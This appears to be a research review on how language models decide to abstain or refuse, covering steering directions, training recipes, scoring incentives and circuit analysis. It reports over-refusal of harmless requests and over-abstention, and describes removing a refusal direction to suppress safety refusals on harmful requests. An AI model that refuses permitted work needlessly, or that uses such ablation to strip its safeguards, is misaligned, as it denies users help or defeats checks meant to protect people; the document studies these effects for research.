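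Steering did change the explanations the models gave for refusing. For each direction, the researchers steered the models on 25 harmful prompts that the models already refused, then had another language model classify the replies. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said that the request was unclear, and with a general safety direction, all of them cited harm or ethics. Llama's explanations were more mixed, and in some cases fewer than half matched the direction's category.

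Sparse autoencoder features suggest how this happens. A small core of features was active across many categories of refusal, while a longer list was active in only one or a few, such as replies with legal disclaimers. A push along any of the directions would increase the activation of both the core features and some of the specific ones. Son and colleagues describe a similar split between common and specific parts, but they also claim that the common part comes first.

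Suppressing the safety direction again affected the categories differently. It removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. These results are less consistent than the steering results, because the same suppression reversed at most 14% of refusals on a pooled set of prompts.

### Shared exit, separate triggers

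The evidence suggests that "I don't know" and safety refusals have partly overlapping mechanisms. Steering with the safety direction made Qwen3-4B invent an actress, and probes trained on safety refusals worked well on questions about missing knowledge, neither of which would be expected if the two had nothing in common. But suppressing the safety direction in Llama 3.1 8B did not reduce knowledge-based abstention, as it should have if there were only one mechanism.

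A model would produce most of these results if "I don't know" answers and safety refusals had separate triggers but partly shared the later components that make the model decline. One trigger would respond to unfamiliar names or missing facts, and the other to harmful content. The cosine similarity between the triggers would be low. It would rise when the prompts guarantee that the model is about to decline, because the hidden states would then also contain the effects of the shared components. Strong steering towards either trigger would activate those components, while suppressing one trigger would leave the other working.

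"I don't know" answers and safety refusals may share only a common way of starting a reply. Kazei notes that his experiments on Qwen3-1.7B leave open whether its abstention direction coincides with the safety direction, and the several directions he found there mostly controlled the opening words. "I'm sorry, but" can introduce either a statement about missing records or one about the law. Training models to open the two kinds of reply differently should shrink the overlap if it is mainly in such phrases. If the overlap comes from a shared decision, it should remain in the middle layers after that training.

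### Training one kind without disturbing the other

If "I don't know" and safety refusals share a mechanism, training a model to say "I don't know" more often should also make it refuse more harmless requests. If their mechanisms are separate, developers should be able to adjust each behavior separately with its own training examples.

To choose how to train their models further, Son and colleagues tried knowledge training, safety training, and both in sequence on each model. Knowledge training rewards abstaining on questions the model can't answer. Safety training teaches the model to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones that sound unsafe. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

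| Training added | Trivia: correct | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: abstained | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Knowledge | 52% | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Safety | 49% | 19% | 32% | 12% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57% | 12% | 30% | 15% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42% | 8% | 50% | 75% |

In every row, Llama refused at least 97% of the unsafe requests, which came from the same benchmark as the harmless ones. Knowledge training raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests from 26% to 60%. The rate also rose in Qwen2.5 7B, from 35% to 55%, but fell in Gemma 2 9B, from 83% to 69%.

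Safety training also raised abstention on trivia, from 17% to 32% in Llama, 25% to 40% in Qwen and 12% to 42% in Gemma. In Llama the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the extra abstentions mostly replaced correct answers.

The same row of the table is also evidence against a single control for both behaviours. Safety training made Llama abstain more on trivia but refuse harmless requests less often, and the two rates also moved in opposite directions in Qwen and Gemma. A single control would have moved them together. Training can evidently adjust the two behaviours somewhat independently, even though training for either one also affected the other.

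In all three families, knowledge training followed by safety training kept more correct answers and caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests than the reverse order. This may be because the safety data include harmless requests that the model should answer, so training on them last would correct the excess caution left by the knowledge training.

These comparisons do not control for the effects of training in general. Safety training also lowered Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 66% to 50%, so the model may have lost some trivia answers because training damaged it, rather than because refusals spread to trivia questions. A fair control would give the model the same amount of training on ordinary dialogues without refusals.

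Changing the content of the training examples is another way to limit the spread. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the replies used in safety training into a stock refusal statement and a rationale. Models trained on the rationales alone wrongly refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statements teach models to rely on superficial cues. Nobody seems to have run the matching test for "I don't know", which would train a model to explain what information is missing without a stock apology. If "I don't know" replies and safety refusals share mainly their opening phrases, this training should disturb safety refusals less than the usual "I don't know" training does.

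Steering a finished model is riskier than training it, because a push along one direction affects every request. Itai and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to reduce excessive abstention could also weaken safety. Anyone who adjusts abstention or refusal should therefore measure, before and after, how often the model abstains on questions it can answer and on those it can't, and how often it refuses harmful requests and harmless ones.

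## What does chat tuning add to the base model?

Chat tuning seems to teach a model to reply "I don't know" more than it creates the internal signal that the model lacks an answer. Tamoyan and colleagues found that hidden states in untuned Gemma 2 and Pythia models separate known facts from forgotten ones. Features from the base Gemma 2 2B also change how often its chat version abstains. Tuning has to connect such signals to a reply, and how well it does so depends on which training questions developers label "I don't know" and how they score a wrong guess.

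### The same model before and after tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. It also includes an intermediate version of each, further trained only on example dialogues, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The comparison covers where the models store facts, how they represent truth, how they refuse harmful requests and how confident they are.

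To locate facts, they asked each model to label statements TRUE or FALSE after four worked examples. They ran it on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". Then they ran the false statement again with one hidden state copied from the true run, and computed

M = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

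A high M means the copied state carries information about the fact. Repeating the measurement for every layer and token shows where the information is.

The maps of the base and chat models were nearly identical, with correlations from 0.98 to almost 1 across seven sets of statements in both families. The SFT versions gave similar results, except that Mistral's differed on negated statements about Spanish words, which it could barely classify. One of the seven sets came from the SFT training data, so the result also holds for facts that appear in the tuning data.

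States copied from the base model into the tuned versions nearly always worked, but states copied the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the base model's representations of facts and develops new ones alongside them.

The evidence on storage is fairly coarse. Before comparing the maps, the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and set values in the lower half to zero, which hides small changes. Even so, individual entries sometimes differed by 0.5. The method also locates the hidden states that affect a TRUE or FALSE label, but the weights may store the fact elsewhere.

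To study truthfulness, Du and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from true and false statements in both the base and chat models. They then used each direction to classify statements in the chat model and to steer it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A steering effect of 1 would mean the model completely reversed its labels.

| Test statements | Accuracy, chat direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering, chat direction | Steering, base direction |
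|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction worked about as well as the chat model's own, and the results for Mistral were similar. Each direction came from the other five sets of statements, so it had to generalise to a new subject. But these are short, simple statements, and Servedio and colleagues found that probes do much worse on a model's own answers. Separating true statements from false ones is also a different task from predicting whether the model can answer a question.

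### Refusal changes more than truthfulness

The direction for refusing harmful requests carried over much less well. Du and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and tested it on 100 of each. They removed the direction to suppress refusals of harmful requests and added it to produce refusals of harmless ones. These are the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
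|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model already refused 21% of the harmful requests. Its refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the two tuned versions and almost no effect on the chat model. It did work in one case, when adding it made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT version may be more prone to refusing, and that later preference training reduced this tendency.

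They also tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-1.5-0.5B. Transfer was poor in Gemma, where removing the base direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%. They reported poor transfer in Qwen too, but removing the base direction there lowered these refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% achieved with the chat model's own direction. Adding the base direction worked less well in Qwen, raising refusals of harmless requests to 27%, compared with 68% for the chat model's direction.

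All of these are safety refusals. "I don't know" seems to have a separate trigger, so it may not follow the same pattern. One could test this by building a direction for missing knowledge in each of the base, SFT and chat versions, then swapping the directions between models in the same way. If the base direction controlled abstention in the chat model, tuning would mostly have connected an existing signal to a reply.

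### Confidence and entropy neurons

Chat tuning also changes how much probability a model puts on its chosen tokens. One suspected cause is a group of *entropy neurons* in the last feed-forward block. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect which token scores highest. They act through the final rescaling step to widen or narrow the whole distribution, much as a temperature setting does.

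Du and colleagues looked for them by projecting each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and computing the variance of the result across tokens. They took the ten neurons with the lowest variance from among the quarter with the largest weights. Eight to ten of these were the same before and after tuning in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the shared neurons had very similar weights.

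The researchers conclude that entropy neurons don't explain the change in confidence, but they compared only the neurons' weights. A neuron with the same weights can be more or less active after tuning if its inputs have changed. To rule that out, the researchers would have to compare the neurons' activity on the same questions, or transfer that activity from one model to the other.

### What unfamiliar examples teach

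Chat-tuning dialogues usually include some questions that the base model can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model learns from the replies to these questions, and defaults to similar replies when other questions are unfamiliar.

When a question is familiar, the base model has useful associations between the question and its answer. When it isn't, the model can still reduce its training loss by learning which replies usually follow unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues write this "blind guess" as

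P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

Here the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target for example i, and L is the training loss. The guess P_unf is a single distribution over replies y that does not depend on the question.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. One version trained on correct letters spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Another trained on targets that were half B and half C for unfamiliar questions. As new questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions approached an even spread across all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. Both versions still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

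The experiment closest to abstention measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was to the base model by sampling 12 answers from it and counting the wrong ones. It then trained three versions of the model.

| Where training used "I don't know" | Replies to new unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Mostly wrong answers |
| On unfamiliar questions | Mostly "I don't know" |
| On the same number of questions, regardless of familiarity | The same mix as on familiar questions |

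The last two versions were trained on "I don't know" equally often, but only the one with labels based on familiarity learned when to give that reply. It applied the rule to questions it had not been trained on, which is good evidence that tuning can connect a signal to a reply. This doesn't show what the signal was, because the new questions came from the same collection and their wording or topic could have helped.

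A similar problem affects *reward models*, which score replies during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained some to judge whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model rated nearly every answer to an unfamiliar question as correct, including false ones. When all of them were incorrect, it rated nearly every such answer as incorrect. The researchers found that overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones because they reward invented details.

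### The cost of memorising new facts

Training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it less accurate on other facts, even when the training answers are true. Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on datasets with different shares of Unknown facts, which the model had never produced when sampled. They compared stopping at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with continuing for 50 passes, by which point the model had memorised all of it.

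The table shows the accuracy of models that each trained on a single category of fact.

| Training facts | All test facts, stopped early | All test facts, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test facts, stopped early | HighlyKnown test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
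| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After memorising Unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly under all ten prompts. Training on MaybeKnown facts worked best, even compared with HighlyKnown facts, so some practice on uncertain facts seems to help the model recall them.

The researchers also fitted an equation to accuracy at different points in training:

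Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all examples)

Suppose half of the examples are known and half unknown. If the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones, the equation gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. If it has learned all of both, the equation gives 36.9 + 3.7 − 4.2 = 36.4%. An equation of the same form also fitted questions on seven relations absent from training, with smaller coefficients (3.2 and −3.0).

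Early stopping avoids most of the harm because the model learns the Known examples before the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples also reduces the harm, but barely changes accuracy if training already stops early.

One possible cause of this damage is that the model starts giving newly learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which learning a new fact made the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

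### A recipe for abstention

Developers can also keep the unfamiliar questions and change their labels. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, give a simple recipe, which they tested on OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B:

1. *Ask.* Put every training question to the base model once.
2. *Sort.* If the answer matches the reference, the question goes into the "certain" set. Otherwise it goes into the "uncertain" set.
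3. *Label.* Keep the correct answers for the certain questions. Replace the answers to the uncertain ones with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known".
4. *Train.* Fine-tune the model on both sets for one pass.

This variant is called R-Tuning-R. The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer to every training question and adds a statement that the model is sure or unsure. When asked what field the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "Music", while the R-Tuning-R model said it did not know.

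The cost appears when one counts all the questions, not only those the model chose to answer. Multiplying the published answer rates by the accuracies gives these results for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, the set of factual questions that Seo and colleagues also examined:

| Test questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains as training | Ordinary | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
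| Same domains as training | R-Tuning-R | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% |
| New domains | Ordinary | 43.4% | 56.6% | – |
| New domains | R-Tuning-R | 19.5% | 8.6% | 71.9% |

R-Tuning-R removed most of the wrong answers, but also a large share of the correct ones. One reason is that its labels are based on what the model could answer before training. The base model answered 37.8% of the questions in familiar domains correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 63.7%. Some of that gain may be lucky guessing, but some probably comes from learning what kind of answer each question calls for. R-Tuning-R therefore taught the model to decline questions it could have learned to answer.

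The over-abstention rate is the share of questions the base model had answered correctly that R-Tuning-R declined. Calculated from the same figures, it was about 16% in familiar domains and 49% in new ones for LLaMA-7B, and 17% and 40% for LLaMA-13B. The higher rates in new domains are consistent with R-Tuning-R relying partly on a question's domain, one of the shortcuts that Seo and colleagues described.

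Zhang and colleagues also tested the main version on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions about invented creatures. It declined 87% to 99% of them, compared with at most 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But they used only unanswerable questions from these sets, so a model that declined every question in an unfamiliar style would have scored just as well.

Another variant sorts the questions without an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy and labels the half of the questions with the most disagreement "unsure". Models trained this way generally ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than those trained with the original method, which suggests that the base model's uncertainty is a usable training signal. However, the cut-off is crude because half the questions are labelled "unsure" whether the model knows nearly everything or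 very little.

### The version in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more cautious method that Meta used for its production models. The developers took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. They sampled several answers to each question and used Llama 3 to grade them against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal as the training reply.

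Repeated sampling avoids treating half-known facts as unknown. If a model gets a question right in four of ten attempts, R-Tuning may label the question uncertain because of a single wrong answer. Meta's rule would not, since the answers are not consistently wrong. The questions also concern text that the model saw in pre-training, so a failure means that it did not retain or can't recall the fact, which is different from never having seen a name.

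The developers say the aim of this stage is to train the model to "know what it knows" rather than to add knowledge. They don't measure its effect in their account, so it's unclear how much it changed abstention. This stage may be one reason Llama 3.1 8B abstained on PopQA questions much more often than Mistral 7B in tests by Ji and colleagues.

Access to documents also changes which questions a model can answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore chooses between a correct answer and a refusal based on what the model can do with the retrieved text.

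### Labels fit only the model they came from

A question belongs in the "I don't know" set only if the model being trained can't answer it. Reusing another model's labels often breaks this rule, because models differ in what they can answer. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B answered 26.8% of MMLU questions correctly, while LLaMA-13B answered 41.4%.

If developers sort these questions with LLaMA-7B and then train LLaMA-13B on the labels, at least 14.6% of all questions (41.4 − 26.8) will be labeled "I don't know" even though LLaMA-13B answers them correctly. That is about a third of its correct answers. This minimum applies if LLaMA-13B gets right everything that LLaMA-7B does. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the figure would be 30% (0.414 × 0.732). Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses, since each question has four options, but wrong labels would still be common.

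Using models of equal size does not solve the problem. Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally large models, and each correctly answered hundreds of trivia questions that the other got wrong.

Training LLaMA-13B on another model's labels should have an effect similar to the third condition in Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment, where the model learned to say "I don't know" whether or not a question was familiar. These labels would do less damage than random ones, because models tend to find the same questions hard. But LLaMA-13B would still learn to decline questions whose hidden states resemble those for other facts it knows.

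Labels from a stronger model cause the opposite problem. They include real answers to questions the weaker model can't answer, which trains it to give specific answers to unfamiliar questions.

### Why guessing pays

Correct labels are not enough if later training or selection favours guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most evaluations do favour it, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions, it scores about 10 points by guessing, with about 90 errors, and zero by abstaining on all of them.

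A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

E = p − (1 − p)c

Abstaining scores 0, so answering gives a higher expected score only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Setting the penalty to c = t/(1 − t) makes this threshold exactly t. A threshold of 75%, for example, requires a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The table shows the expected score for answering at different levels of confidence.

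| Threshold t | Penalty | 10% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The proposal is to state the threshold in each question's instructions, in widely used benchmarks as well as specialised hallucination tests. The model could then adjust its caution to the threshold, and graders could apply the rule objectively even if the threshold were arbitrary.

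Benchmarks such as Omni-MATH and HLE (a collection of very hard questions) give no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks with the same rule. Some use language models as graders, which occasionally accept wrong answers and so slightly increase the expected score from guessing.

The arithmetic shows which behaviour scores highest, but not that a given model learned to guess for this reason. Benchmarks mostly affect models indirectly, when developers use them to choose between versions. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers affects models more directly, and it often uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as its reward. *TIAR* (2026), which presents a method for training abstention, argues that this reward teaches a model to guess like a good test taker.

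Kang and colleagues tested the effect of two reward schemes on Llama 2 7B. In both, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In the first, abstaining also lost 3 points, so it was no better than a wrong answer, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. In the second, abstaining scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score only when the probability p of being correct was above 60% (2p − 3(1 − p) > 0). The model increasingly abstained instead.

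### Rewarding abstention without overdoing it

Developers can get the same threshold by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" t, answering has the higher expected score only when p is greater than t. But this reward may make a model abstain more often without making it much better at choosing when to abstain.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" between −0.5 and 0.3 on multiple-choice medical questions. Its results for two small chat models include the following:

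| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 48.7% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

At a reward of −0.25, Granite's abstentions were only slightly better than random. Declining 7% of the questions at random would have removed about 3.4 percentage points of correct answers and 3.6 of wrong ones, while Granite's abstentions removed 2.7 and 4.4. At a reward of 0.3, it declined every question, including the half it had answered correctly under the lowest reward.

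Qwen was much more selective than Granite. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, and it was right on about 83% of the questions it still answered. Assuming it answered every question at first, its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 48.7% of all questions, so nearly half of its abstentions replaced correct answers. The contrast suggests that a reward can make a model abstain more often, but that the model also needs a good enough signal to abstain on the right questions.

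The same method failed on open-ended questions because the models rarely said "I don't know". Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies that a model produces during training. For example, if a model abstains once in 1,000 replies and training samples eight replies per question, only about 0.8% of questions will produce an abstention to reward. Supervised examples like those in R-Tuning could solve this by making abstentions common enough to sample.

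A model that always abstains can be just as hard to change as one that never does. Many training methods compare several replies to the same question. If every reply is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the comparison provides no signal for changing the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors.

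Over-abstention remains a problem for less extreme methods. TruthRL, a 2025 method, scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. *KARL* (2026) concludes that explicit rewards like TruthRL's reduce hallucination but still cause models to abstain too often and answer less accurately.

Some newer methods therefore adjust the abstention reward to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and its basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated accuracy on the question. If p is 0.8, the expected reward is 0.8 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining. If p is 0.2, these values are reversed. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when p is below 50%, as it does with a fixed abstention reward of 0.5, but the difference in expected reward between the right and wrong choice is twice as large.

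A second term lowers the reward for abstaining when the model declines too many questions in a batch, and raises it when the model declines too few. This term can correct the overall abstention rate, but it doesn't identify which questions the model should decline. The method depends on its estimates of p for that, and these need updating as the model learns because they describe it at one point in training.

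## Why do models answer when internal signals say they should not?

Chat models still answer many questions they should decline, and making them larger or letting them reason longer does not reliably fix this. One explanation is that a signal to abstain exists inside the network but comes too late, or is too weak, to change the reply. There is good evidence that the signal exists, but much weaker evidence that its timing or strength explains most wrong answers.

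### Six reasons to abstain

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They distinguish six situations that call for abstention:

- *Answer unknown.* Nobody has settled the question, as with an unsolved scientific problem.
- *False premise.* "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" assumes that some leopards have wings.
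- *Stale.* The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- *Subjective.* The answer depends on a person's views or experience.
- *Underspecified context.* A problem leaves out something necessary, such as the patient's details in a medical question.
- *Underspecified intent.* The wording doesn't settle what the user wants to know, for example which country the question is about.

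Facts that exist but that the model never learned have no category of their own.

The main measure is *abstention recall*, the share of questions a model abstains on, out of those where it should. Correcting a false premise or adding a clear caveat also counts as abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have biased its judgments.

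The main comparison covered ten models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Average recall was almost the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open series of models saved at successive stages of chat tuning. Training on example dialogues and preferences raised recall on most kinds of question but lowered it on questions with underspecified contexts. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers then reduced recall. They suspect this happened because the training rewarded clear-cut correct answers. This explanation fits the incentive to guess when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

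Training for reasoning had a similar effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1 32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, with the chat models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on maths and science, which this training targets. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its abstention didn't improve on one set of unanswerable maths problems and got worse on another. The written reasoning often expressed doubt, yet the final reply still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

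### Abstention in newer models

The models in that comparison are now old, but its result for reasoning has held up. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and again found that reasoning training made abstention worse relative to answering.

Benchmarks of factual recall give the most current figures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from a company that tests AI models, covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. It gives credit for correct answers, subtracts for wrong ones and has no penalty for declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the first version, which introduced this penalty for wrong guesses. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

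Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Among the questions a model didn't get right, the share it answered wrongly is lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46.

If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on 5%, while Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on 22%. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is therefore about 69%, meaning it gave a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions it didn't get right.

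A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

Abstention rates can also reflect general caution more than a response to the particular question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a test of eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with Claude models between 36% and 49%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two models. The test doesn't show that the models failed to act on an internal signal, because a model that couldn't recognise the correct option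 would be expected to abstain about as often with or without it.

Extra text can also make models less likely to abstain. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), models answer from retrieved documents, and each question begins with a short scenario about a player. Ten models correctly abstained 50.9% of the time with the scenario and 57.4% without it, but they attempted answerable questions about as often in both cases.

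*Know2Guess* (2026) reports abstention rates for small open models. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions that called for it and on 6% of those it should have answered. Qwen3-8B abstained on 100% of the first group and 36% of the second, while Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the first.

### The commit-abstain margin

These benchmarks measure replies. To study what happens before a reply begins, Nguyen and colleagues compare the scores a model gives to possible first tokens. They call a set of 17 tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", abstention tokens, because in their tests these usually began a reply that withheld an answer. Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The *commit-abstain margin* for a question x is

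Δ(x) = highest answer-token score − highest abstention-token score

The scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. Suppose a model is asked who will win the 2050 World Cup and gives "Brazil" 15.0, "France" 14.1, "I" 13.2 and "Unknown" 10.5. The margin is 15.0 − 13.2 = 1.8, so the model favours answering. Under greedy decoding, the sign of the margin shows whether the first token is one of the 17.

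The first token is a good guide to ordinary replies: the sign of its margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. The match may be worse after an intervention, since Kazei could make Qwen3-1.7B begin a reply as if abstaining, only for the model to answer anyway.

Because the final hidden state is a sum, the margin can be split among the components that contributed to it:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ vₖ(x)

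Here κ(x) covers the initial token encoding and constant terms, and vₖ(x) is the contribution of component k, either an attention head or a feed-forward block. The researchers compute vₖ(x) by multiplying the component's output by the difference between the vocabulary vectors of the two top tokens. They hold the network's final rescaling factor fixed because otherwise the contributions wouldn't add up.

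In the World Cup example, the parts might be:

| Part of the network | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Initial encoding and constants | +0.4 |
| Early feed-forward block | +2.1 |
| Middle attention head | +1.3 |
| Late attention head | −0.8 |
| Late feed-forward block | −1.2 |
| Margin | +1.8 |

The two late components push towards abstaining by only 2.0 in total. If they had pushed by 4.0, the margin would have been −0.2 and the model would have started to abstain.

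Nguyen and colleagues applied this to ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table averages their results over the ten models.

| Dataset | Why some questions are unanswerable | AUROC of margin | Unanswerable questions favouring an answer | Answerable questions favouring abstention |
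|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | No definite answer exists | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage lacks the answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. But 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

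The last two columns show that these models wrongly favoured abstention about as often as answering, and on MuSiQue they did so four times as often. Qwen 3.5 9B wrongly favoured abstention on 45% of answerable questions here, compared with 6% unnecessary abstention in *Know2Guess*, so a model's caution evidently depends a great deal on the questions.

### Finding the components that matter

A large contribution to the margin isn't enough to show that a component matters, because it may be the same for every question. To find components that help distinguish the two kinds of question, the researchers gave each candidate a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's own weights unchanged and fitted the gates in three steps:

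1. *Fit freely.* Adjust all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. *Push the gates open.* Starting from those values, add pressure towards 1. A component whose gate stays below 0.5 is "abstention-promoting".
3. *Push the gates closed.* Starting again from step 1, add pressure towards 0. A component whose gate stays above 0.5 is "commitment-promoting".

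Components that only follow the pressure are irrelevant. The researchers call the rest the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's heads and feed-forward blocks (median 5.2%). Adding κ(x) to the circuit's contributions alone gives a margin with the right sign in 88% of cases.

The two labels are misleading, however. A gate's behaviour depends on the component's average contribution on answerable questions minus its average on unanswerable ones. Ignoring interactions between gates, the label is "commitment-promoting" when this difference is positive and "abstention-promoting" when it is negative. The third row below is Nguyen and colleagues' example, and the others are invented.

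| Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | Commitment-promoting |
| 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
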